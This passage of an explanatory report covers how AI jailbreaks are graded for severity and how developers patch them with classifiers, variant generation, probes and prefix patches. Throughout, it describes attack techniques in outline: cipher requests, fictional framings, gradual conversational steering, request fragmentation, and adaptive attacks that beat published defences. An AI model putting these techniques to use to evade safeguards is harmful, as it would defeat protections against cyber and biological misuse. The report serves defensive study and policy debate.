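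Graders may raise the level they compute if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it. The ban on lowering it prevents a company from calculating a high level and then arguing it down because a suspension would be expensive. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include outputs that are dangerous enough on their own, jailbreaks with no fix available soon, and combinations with other unfixed weaknesses.

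*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A prompt that produces a harmless example of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through a web form, is CJS-0 because common tutorials contain the same thing.

### How the same output can fall to zero

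Anthropic's best illustration is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used free software that records what other programs do. Attackers could run their own code on a server by getting the software to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model and made it find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, but the jailbreak would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on this flaw. The total score could then have been too low for a vulnerability that put so many servers at risk. Graders could have raised the severity level because the output was a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

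Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find the same flaw, Log4Shell. The model's output is the same as in the first case, but every scanner already detects this flaw, so the output adds nothing to what an attacker has. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This is a sensible way to decide which reports deserve attention, but it can mislead graders. Someone who finds a jailbreak may test it on an old flaw because that is safe and easy to check. The result would be useless to an attacker, but the same technique might also make the model reveal unknown flaws. A grader who scores only the demonstration would classify a dangerous technique as informational.

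Moussouris says the tests in the Amazon report used known and planted vulnerabilities, which weaker models could find too. To judge how severe the technique was, a grader would also have to try it on code with flaws that only the unguarded Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its public account doesn't describe such a test.

Software security has a standard score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as modelled on it. However, the basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so it normally stays the same when other attack tools improve, while a CJS level can fall even though nobody has changed the model, the safeguards or the jailbreak.

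### What the level commits a developer to do

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak, but it has described only one response in any detail. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government.

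The promise for severe jailbreaks covers starting work on a patch but sets no deadline for finishing one. It applies only after Anthropic confirms the severity, and confirmation may be the slow part. After the Amazon report, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and other partners. It had to reproduce the results, run other models on the same tasks and reach a conclusion that officials would accept.

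Suppose a report arrives on Friday evening and the team monitoring the reporting channels reads it within an hour. Engineers reproduce the jailbreak by Saturday morning, but specialists don't judge it critical until Sunday evening. Anthropic could begin acting two days after the report and still keep its promise to act immediately. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours, so an adversary with a similar model could finish about three such attacks in those two days.

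A developer can avoid this delay by acting before it has graded the jailbreak's severity. It might restrict the affected type of request as soon as its engineers reproduce the jailbreak, then relax the restriction if the severity turns out to be low. Legitimate users would lose some access for a day or two because of reports that later prove harmless, but that is a much smaller loss than a 19-day suspension.

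Anthropic has published no response time for low-, medium- or high-severity jailbreaks. Developers could publish a target for each level, as many software companies do for ordinary vulnerabilities, so that outsiders could compare the targets with actual repair times. Without targets, two companies using the same scale could agree that a jailbreak is high severity, yet one might fix it in a day and the other in a month.

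CNAS recommended that governments also match their response to the severity of the jailbreak. The options include patching it, restricting access to users with verified identities, and ending public access. If a jailbreak unlocks hacking abilities, officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if some attackers already had the technique.

### A second version in November

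In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0, an initial release, against different jailbreaks and accept public comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

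The framework resembles Anthropic's draft, although Tom's Hardware had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Graders score each of four features from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The combined scores produce a rating from low to critical.

The Forum gives capability gain more control over the rating by treating it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Suppose a secret jailbreak that fully unlocks a powerful model gets 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 6. A popular trick that barely improves on existing tools gets 1, 1, 2 and 3, a total of 7. Simple addition ranks the popular trick higher, but a ceiling based on its small capability gain could prevent that.

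The Forum gives its top score for capability gain when a jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, so the loss of ability that Zhu and colleagues measured is directly relevant to severity. The lowest score, zero, is for a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools, which is a different comparison. A weak model with no working safeguards would meet both descriptions. The ceiling suggests that it should score zero, but graders need an explicit rule for the scores in between.

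The Forum also explains that a zero means the developer should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless. This is clearer than Anthropic's label "informational", which could lead a developer to record a report and do nothing.

### Which tools set the baseline?

Graders judge capability gain by comparison with existing tools, and two honest graders could choose different tools. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already called this "baselining challenge" an open question. For the comparison, Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit collections and similar public resources, and the company's Fable 5 tests also included other companies' models.

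It is unclear whether the baseline should include jailbroken models. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the jailbroken versions of these models count as widely available tools, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enables the same tasks would provide no capability gain. Each developer could then excuse its failures by pointing to a competitor's, and the company with the weakest safeguards would lower the standard for everyone.

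If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model for $58, a large safety margin on Fable 5 mostly inconveniences its legitimate users. The fairest baseline for severity is probably what a typical attacker can obtain with modest effort, counting the cost of jailbreaking another model. The measurement would have to be dated, because competitors also patch their models.

The comparison also depends on how reliably the tools work. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a certain vulnerability in 90% of its runs, while a freely available one finds it in 5%. The weaker model needs about 45 independent runs to have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. This difference matters little if a program can check each answer, but if an expert has to check them by hand, the stronger model saves a great deal of work. Anthropic's rubric allows for this by lowering the score when an expert must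 separate good outputs from bad ones.

The baseline for capability gain can change within months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports a test in which models had to develop working exploits for the Chrome browser. Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, succeeded in 50. With its safeguards removed, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked this ability would have scored high for capability gain in June but much lower once GLM-5.3 was available.

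Anthropic ran those tests while calling for more AI regulation, so it had an interest in the result. But Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had also found GLM-5.3's abilities close to those of Mythos. Tom's Hardware adds that running an unguarded copy at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. A government could afford that more easily than a lone criminal, so whether those abilities are "widely available" also depends on the attacker.

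The scale measures the danger that one jailbreak adds, which helps a company decide what to fix first. If open-weight models can do more of the same harm every year, more jailbreaks will deserve a zero even as the total danger grows. A regulator that tracked only the number of severe jailbreaks could mistake the lower grades for greater safety.

### Should developers grade their own failures?

A high grade can embarrass a developer, delay a product or bring in the government, so a company has reasons to choose a low one. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level only partly reduces this incentive, because the company still chooses the scores that determine the level. The incentive is strongest for the capability gain score, because if a grader decides that other tools can do the same work, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

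Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a jailbreak one company considers extremely serious may hardly interest another. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In their experience, companies listen to researchers but dispute the severity of findings, decide on their own when to release fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

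They welcomed the CJS scale but wanted developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. They also proposed letting researchers appeal a grade to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so. The company would keep control of urgent fixes, but outsiders could see if it habitually graded jailbreaks too low.

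In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company and publish repair times. Gleave has an interest in this proposal because FAR.AI could gain work or influence from more outside testing. The need for a clearinghouse exists regardless of that interest, since no single company can see how the others grade and fix the same jailbreak.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency grade severity. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on models across the industry. A government team would have no product of its own to favour when comparing models, and it may know about threats that companies don't. But officials might exaggerate a danger because people will blame them more for an attack than for an unnecessary suspension. The Fable 5 case is a good reason to require published criteria, whoever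 does the grading.

A company can't wait for an outside severity rating if someone may already be using a jailbreak. It could set a provisional rating within hours and restrict the model based on it, while an independent body reviews the rating over the following days. The reviewer should see the original prompts and test results, because the rating can depend on which models were used for comparison.

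The choice of axes also affects how severe a jailbreak appears. CNAS proposed four axes, including "depth", which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum has a separate axis for this. A technique that works for one answer may fail halfway through a long attack, so depth would help identify jailbreaks that can support a complete operation. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, used alongside a bounty programme, that rises when a jailbreak affects more models and vendors. This would prioritise techniques that several companies need to fix together.

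### Would the scale work for biology?

Anthropic and the Forum designed their scales for cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for similar work on other catastrophic risks, and pointed out that Anthropic's reporting channels already differ by subject. Its programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks is unpaid but open to everyone, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Its weapons bounty pays participants, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement and can't see the grading rubric.

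Breadth, or how many different questions a jailbreak works on, would also be a good measure of severity in biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question has limited value. How easy a jailbreak is to find also matters, because Anthropic expected novices to rely mainly on public ones.

A biology scale would need a different definition of capability gain from the cyber scale, which gives its top score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts. Anthropic's weapons standard was largely about novices, and advice that an experienced virologist finds elementary could still help a beginner complete a step they would otherwise have failed. The biology scale should therefore measure how much more a person with basic training can do with the jailbreak.

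That is much harder to measure than whether a weaker model can find the same software flaw. A security researcher can often run an exploit on a test computer and see whether it works. In biology, graders can check an answer for accurate details, as they did in Anthropic's bounty challenge, but accurate details don't show whether a novice could complete the work in a laboratory.

0DIN avoids the measurement problem by using fixed checklists of dangerous content, including one for anthrax. Checklists are quick and consistent, but information already in textbooks can score highly. A developer could use a checklist to set a provisional severity level within hours, then ask biosecurity specialists how much the answers would help a novice.

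The argument for lowering a jailbreak's severity grade as tools spread is also weaker in biology. When many models can find the same software flaw, defenders can use them to find and repair it too. Defenders gain no comparable way to repair the problem when instructions for making a pathogen spread. A biology jailbreak might therefore deserve a rapid fix even if it adds little to what other models already reveal, because a slight increase in an attacker's chance of success matters when the harm could be immense.

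## How is a jailbreak patched?

A developer can respond to a confirmed, serious jailbreak in several ways, which differ greatly in speed and in how many people they affect. Suspending an account takes minutes and affects one user, while retraining a model takes weeks or longer and changes the service for everyone. A developer can also start with a crude response that works at once and replace it with a more precise one later.

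In 2025 Anthropic listed four considerations that would determine how it responded to a jailbreak: whether the jailbreak was public, how much it unlocked, what resources each possible response needed, and how much each would disrupt legitimate users. By these criteria, a public universal jailbreak for weapons questions could justify a blunt response the same day, while a narrow one known only to the person who reported it could wait for a careful patch.

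### The options, from fastest to slowest

The time for retraining a classifier comes from Anthropic and applies to adjustments that don't change how the whole system works. The other times are rough estimates, counted from when the developer confirms the jailbreak.

| Response | Time | What it stops | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Minutes | One user, who may open another account | None, unless the developer suspends the wrong person |
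| Block a pattern | Minutes to hours | Prompts with the same wording or structure | Low if the pattern is specific |
| Tighten a classifier's threshold | Hours | Attacks that the classifier already finds somewhat suspicious | More false positives on borderline requests |
| Route a topic to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing already exists | Any attack whose topic the classifier recognises | Weaker answers on the whole topic |
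| Retrain the classifier | Often 1–10 days | The known technique and many variants | Some new false positives |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Possibly the behaviour behind the jailbreak | Unintended changes to other answers |
| Withdraw the model | Immediate | Every jailbreak of that model | Complete loss of the model |

Suspending an account removes one user but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. This can be enough for a while if only that user knows the jailbreak, but it does almost nothing against one posted on a public forum.

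The bakery's owner could block a pattern by rejecting every message that mentions both an old baker and an apprentice. A customer could get around this within a minute by writing about a pastry chef and a trainee. The block would still stop people who copy the original prompt word for word, as the novices who worried Anthropic most are likely to do.

Tightening a threshold also requires no training. A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Suppose the bakery blocks at 80 out of 100, and conversations using the play trick score about 70. Lowering the threshold to 65 blocks those conversations, along with every harmless one that scores between 65 and 80. If the trick brings the score down to 5, no usable threshold will catch it. Anthropic can enlarge the safety margin on its Fable 5 classifiers this way.

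Routing makes a false positive less annoying, because the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked so that the company could offer the model for other subjects. A rule this broad only has to detect biology, so it can stop a jailbreak that nobody has seen. It fails if the jailbreak disguises the subject as well as the purpose. The fallback model must also be unable to give the dangerous help, and Anthropic judged that Opus 5 could give a malicious user less help than Fable 5 could.

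Retraining the model can in principle change the behaviour that a jailbreak exploits, so that protection no longer depends on a separate classifier. But retraining changes parameters that the model also uses for unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry and correcting spreadsheets, so the developer has to retest all of the model's abilities.

Withdrawing the model works immediately, but it is listed last because it is the last resort. Restoring it can take much longer, particularly if the developer doesn't control the decision. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement that restored Fable 5 as a "fragile truce".

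### Turning one attack into a thousand

Retraining the classifier is the central method because it can cover variants of a jailbreak without blocking a whole topic. But a classifier learns from examples, and a newly discovered jailbreak provides very few, so developers can have a language model write more.

Suppose the bakery has a single transcript of the play trick. Its engineers use a language model to describe the trick in general terms, as a request for a fictional scene in which an expert teaches a beginner the secret. They use the model again to write new prompts that apply the same trick to other recipes, such as the sourdough or the rum cake. After a few hundred repetitions, they have a large collection of attacks with different characters, wording and targets.

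Next, the engineers add harmless examples to the training data. If every play in the data is an attack, the classifier will probably learn that plays are attacks, because that is the simplest rule that fits. They therefore include plays without recipes, questions about opening hours, and requests for the few recipes the bakery publishes. The choice of harmless examples largely determines how many innocent customers the patch will block.

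The engineers then retrain the classifier until it gives the attacks high scores and the harmless messages low ones. They test it on attacks it hasn't seen, to count how many it misses, and on new harmless messages, to count the false positives. They change the examples and retrain until both numbers are acceptable, then release the new classifier.

The method works best if the developer finds the first example of a jailbreak early. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024) and called the writing of variants "jailbreak proliferation". They pointed out that much depends on whether people try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before they use it for something dangerous. If they do, the developer may be able to collect examples before anyone gets serious help.

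### Five defences compared

Attackers had publicly broken several promising fixed defences within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, therefore created a new benchmark to measure how well a defence could adapt after an attack had succeeded.

The benchmark uses six attack strategies. In one, the attacker writes the request in a cipher, and in another the attacker gradually leads a conversation towards a forbidden subject. For each strategy, the researchers prepared one set of attacks for the defence to learn from, a second set of the same type for testing, and a third set that used an altered version of the strategy. For example, a defence that had learned from one kind of cipher was also tested on a different kind. The three sets used different harmful requests, so a defence couldn't succeed just by memorising the subjects.

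The researchers tested the defences on three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a classifier that checked prompts before the model answered. For each jailbreak strategy, another language model tried to write 1,000 variants of the attacks the defence had seen.

| Defence | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts | Best on both known and altered attacks |
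| Regex | A language model writes text patterns to block | Strong on known attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple statistical classifier on the lists | Also weakened considerably on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than regex or embedding |
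| Defence prompt | Adds text to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from extra variants |

Guard fine-tuning on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of known attack types by a factor of more than 240, and of altered ones by a factor of more than 15. With these reductions, an attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time if it was a known type and about 3% of the time if it was altered.

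All five methods made both known and altered attacks less successful. Pattern blocking did surprisingly well on known types, reducing their success more than 15-fold from a single example. That makes it a reasonable stopgap while a classifier is being trained, but a poor permanent fix because it is weak against altered attacks.

The variants account for much of guard fine-tuning's advantage. Without them, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining, averaged over known and altered types, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variants. Regex and embedding also improved with variants, but the success rate of attacks against them fell only by about half. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped guard fine-tuning less than adding more variants did, and less consistently. A developer in a hurry would therefore probably do better to write more variants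 with the model it has than to wait for a better one.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, but the comparison probably favoured it because the researchers took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledged that the classifier had partly adapted to that collection. A vaccine researcher's questions might look very different from anything in it.

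The benchmark also assumes that the developer can recognise every successful attack afterwards, and nobody in the experiment tried to get past the retrained classifier. The results therefore show how much a developer can learn from one example it already has, before attackers respond.

### A test on later attacks

Anthropic tried the same approach in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking its earlier classifiers. It split the prompts in half by date, generated variants from the earlier half, trained on those, and tested the result on the later half. This matches real patching, where developers can train only on attacks that have already happened.

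The success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, roughly a twentyfold reduction. If that half contained 8,000 prompts, successful ones fell from about 880 to about 42. Peng and colleagues found a similar improvement for altered attacks. The similarity is plausible because later attackers would have repeated some old techniques and changed others.

But the people in the later half were attacking the old classifier, before the patch existed, so they weren't trying to get around it. The 0.53% therefore measures how well the patch covers attacks people were already developing. A determined attacker facing the new classifier would probably do better.

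The patch also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the classifier wrongly blocked about one more question in every 28. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably started to block more general biology, and expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would help. Both rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because most people never ask such questions, but they are a better guide to what a biology student would experience.

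### Why release takes longer than training

Anthropic needed less than three hours to build and evaluate a new classifier, but deployment could add days. If deployment takes three days, building and evaluating the classifier account for less than 4% of the total time, so faster training would hardly shorten the time the jailbreak keeps working.

Anthropic didn't say why patching takes days, but one likely cause is the need to check the patch on real traffic. A test set contains only the harmless requests that the engineers thought of, and users send many others. Suppose again that a model handles 10 million conversations a day. If a patch raised the share of conversations refused from 0.05% to 0.10%, the model would refuse 5,000 more every day, and engineers probably wouldn't detect the change with a test set of a few thousand prompts.

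Developers can look for such problems with a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier judges real conversations but doesn't block any of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. That deployment tested an entirely new system, and an urgent patch couldn't wait a month.

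A developer can count refusals quickly. By a standard statistical calculation, distinguishing a refusal rate of 0.05% from one of 0.06% takes roughly 900,000 conversations for each version, or about two hours of traffic in this example. Checking whether the refusals are correct takes longer because people have to read them. If reviewers spend five minutes on each of 300 flagged conversations, they need 25 hours, or most of a working day for four people. Traffic also changes over the week, so a shadow deployment on a Sunday may include few of the laboratory scientists who are most likely to trigger a biology classifier on Monday morning.

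The developer must then install the patch everywhere that people use the model. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own platform and apps, and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. If a developer patches the model on its own website but not on a partner's platform, anyone with an account on the partner's platform can still use the jailbreak.

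A developer can patch faster by accepting a higher risk of false positives. It might release the patch to a small share of users within hours, monitor refusals, and expand or reverse the release accordingly. This provides some protection sooner, but an attacker whose account isn't in the first group can continue as before. For a severe jailbreak, it may be better to release the patch to everyone at once. If it wrongly refuses 0.3% of conversations for three days, about 90,000 people will get an unhelpful answer, but that harm is small compared with the benefit of closing a universal weapons jailbreak three days earlier.

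A fix can still reach users within a day, as OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent did, although that one partly concerned conventional software flaws.

### Narrowing a patch that blocks too much

A hurried patch tends to block too much, and correcting it can take longer than making it. Anthropic's work on the Fable 5 biology classifier illustrates this, although the company made that classifier broad as a precaution before launch, not in response to a jailbreak.

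*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules for what the classifier should block and allow, and a language model generates training examples from it. To cover a new threat or permit a harmless use, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without having to collect them from users.

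Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe the permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked harmful and dual-use requests. The process took several weeks. After the update on 7 August, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model, Opus 5. People could ask Fable 5 to explain their blood tests, but it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

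Retraining probably took a small part of those weeks. It takes time to decide where to draw the line between treating a disease and spreading it, and to get experts to agree, and more computing power doesn't speed this up. Variant generation avoids this work because it assumes that the existing line is correct and that the classifier only failed to recognise a trick.

Some reductions in false positives come from allowing requests that used to be prohibited. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities with the model. Some of the earlier blocks that count as false positives under the new rules were therefore intentional. The classifier may also have become more accurate, but the 60% figure doesn't show by how much.

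### When retraining isn't enough

In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected some attacks to expose weaknesses too fundamental for more training examples to fix. It planned to address these with new defence techniques or changes to the architecture, which would take weeks to months.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an older Anthropic system in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the model's answer. Attackers found two ways to exploit this division. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Training the answer classifier on more examples could not fix the second problem, because without the prompt it cannot tell that "food flavouring" means a dangerous chemical in a particular conversation.

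These attacks made the model much less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The researchers still took the weakness seriously, because the difference between the two suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. This increased the computation the safeguards needed by half. To reduce it, they added a small classifier that checked every exchange and sent only suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the larger classifier. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations. The model performs these calculations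 anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

To compare the systems, the researchers paid people to attack them and counted the "high-risk" jailbreaks. A jailbreak was high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
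|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is very large, but the evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because one high-risk jailbreak is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If the final system were as easy to break as the older one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system. Bounty participants had not found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

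The researchers compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers. This comparison makes the new design look better than it is, because the researchers' own version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Both intermediate designs also had lower refusal rates than the final one, so most of the drop from 0.38% seems to have come from something other than the new architecture.

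Cheap classifiers make later patches easier. A developer that runs a new classifier in shadow mode alongside the old one pays for both, which matters less when each costs little. The two-stage design also lets the developer tighten a threshold with fewer new refusals. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and doubling that share would roughly double a small computing bill. The system would refuse only those extra exchanges that the combined score of both stages still marked as harmful.

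The drawback of probes is that each depends on the internals of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model and may have to repeat a patch several times. A separate classifier can guard several models, so one patch can cover them all.

### A patch that users attach to the model

Customers run open-weight models on their own computers, and sending them a whole retrained model is cumbersome. In *Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025), Arif, Murugesan and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research developed a patch small enough to distribute on its own.

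A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch is 50 extra lists that don't correspond to real words, and the customer's software places them in front of every prompt. Training changes only these numbers, not the model's own parameters.

The first stage of training teaches the patch to make the original model reproduce a safer model's answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to train the patch to make the original model favor the safer answer.

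On a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the patch reduced toxic language by 69%. It took 1.7 hours to train and added 2.5% to the cost of running the model. The larger version of LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable parts inside the model, reduced toxicity by 73% but took 2.3 hours to train and added 24% to the running cost. In a separate test with 320 harmful requests, the patched models resisted about as well as the safer models they had learned from.

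This speed is misleading for a new jailbreak, because the method needs a safer model to imitate. If the jailbreak works on every model the developer has, the developer must first produce the safe answers some other way. The experiments covered only small open models, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies host.

Patches can lose their effect when combined. The researchers trained one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias. With the toxicity patch alone, the toxic rate on their test prompts fell from 100% to 43%. When they averaged the two patches, the rate returned to 100%. When they trained the second patch on top of the first and used both, the rate was 83%, even though they had mixed old toxicity examples into the training. These results are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that simply joining patches is enough to cover several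 risks.

The best compromise was to keep a single patch and train it further on the bias examples, again mixed with old toxicity examples. This gave a toxic rate of 58%. Even then, fixing the bias problem undid part of the toxicity fix. Developers who retrain a classifier after every new jailbreak should likewise keep the old attacks in the training data and rerun them before each release.

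## Do patches hold, and where can they not reach?

Rerunning old attacks before a release shows whether the patches still block them. How often the developer has to patch again depends on how much work the next jailbreak will take, which these tests don't measure.

In an earlier example, 100 skilled people spent a combined 1,000 hours a month attacking a system and found about one universal jailbreak a month. If each fix takes three days, the group has a working jailbreak about 10% of the time. If patching makes new jailbreaks four times as hard to find, the group finds one every four months and has a working one about 2.5% of the time. But if the group can modify a patched jailbreak to work again in 100 hours, it finds ten a month and has a working one about 63% of the time, even though each fix still takes three days.

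### The case that patches add up

Many jailbreaks are variations on a few ideas. A classifier trained on a thousand versions of one idea may learn what they have in common and block versions nobody has tried yet. Attackers then need a new idea, which takes more skill than rewording an old one. Each patch also removes a technique that a novice could have copied, and Anthropic worried most about harm from such copying.

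Peng and colleagues' benchmark supports this, since retraining on one example of each attack also made altered versions much less successful. Anthropic saw a similar gain on attacks that bounty participants had used against an early version of its classifiers. The version it was preparing to release in May 2025 missed 1.7% of these attacks, compared with 6.9% for an older system in which thousands of hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak.

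Government testing in biology supports the same conclusion. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An AISI expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the older system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI credits extra layers of safeguards as well as faster remediation, so patches explain only part of the difference. The report doesn't name the systems, which may come from different companies.

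FAR.AI's tests suggest that keeping up with known attacks makes jailbreaks much more expensive to find. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking with Grok 4.5 cost $24. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

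A patch may also be useful even if it doesn't stop every attempt. OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. If a jailbreak works 95% of the time and one failure ends the attack, the chance of getting through 50 exchanges is only about 8%. But an attacker who can retry blocked steps needs only about 53 attempts to get through all 50. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest if the developer responds to blocked attempts, for instance by suspending the account.

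### The case that attackers stay ahead

An attacker can study a patched system for as long as they like and needs to find only one way through. They also keep what they learned from breaking the previous version. OpenAI values the knowledge that many of its outside testers build up in the same way from one launch to the next.

The strongest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

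Three of the defences trained a model on known attacks, much as a developer does when it retrains a model after a jailbreak. One of these let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Four other defences were separate detectors. Adapted attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

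These results don't apply directly to jailbreak patches. Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop agent hijacking rather than jailbreaks. The automated attacks on the detectors could also use the detectors' confidence scores, which a developer would normally hide from users. Most importantly, nobody updated the defences during the study. The study is good evidence that training once on known attacks gives little protection against a determined attacker. A company that patches every week is in a better position, although it is still reacting to attacks that have already happened.

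AISI's repeated tests of OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards are closer to the real situation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards and added new classifiers for GPT-5.6, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The fixes therefore did not obviously increase the time AISI needed.

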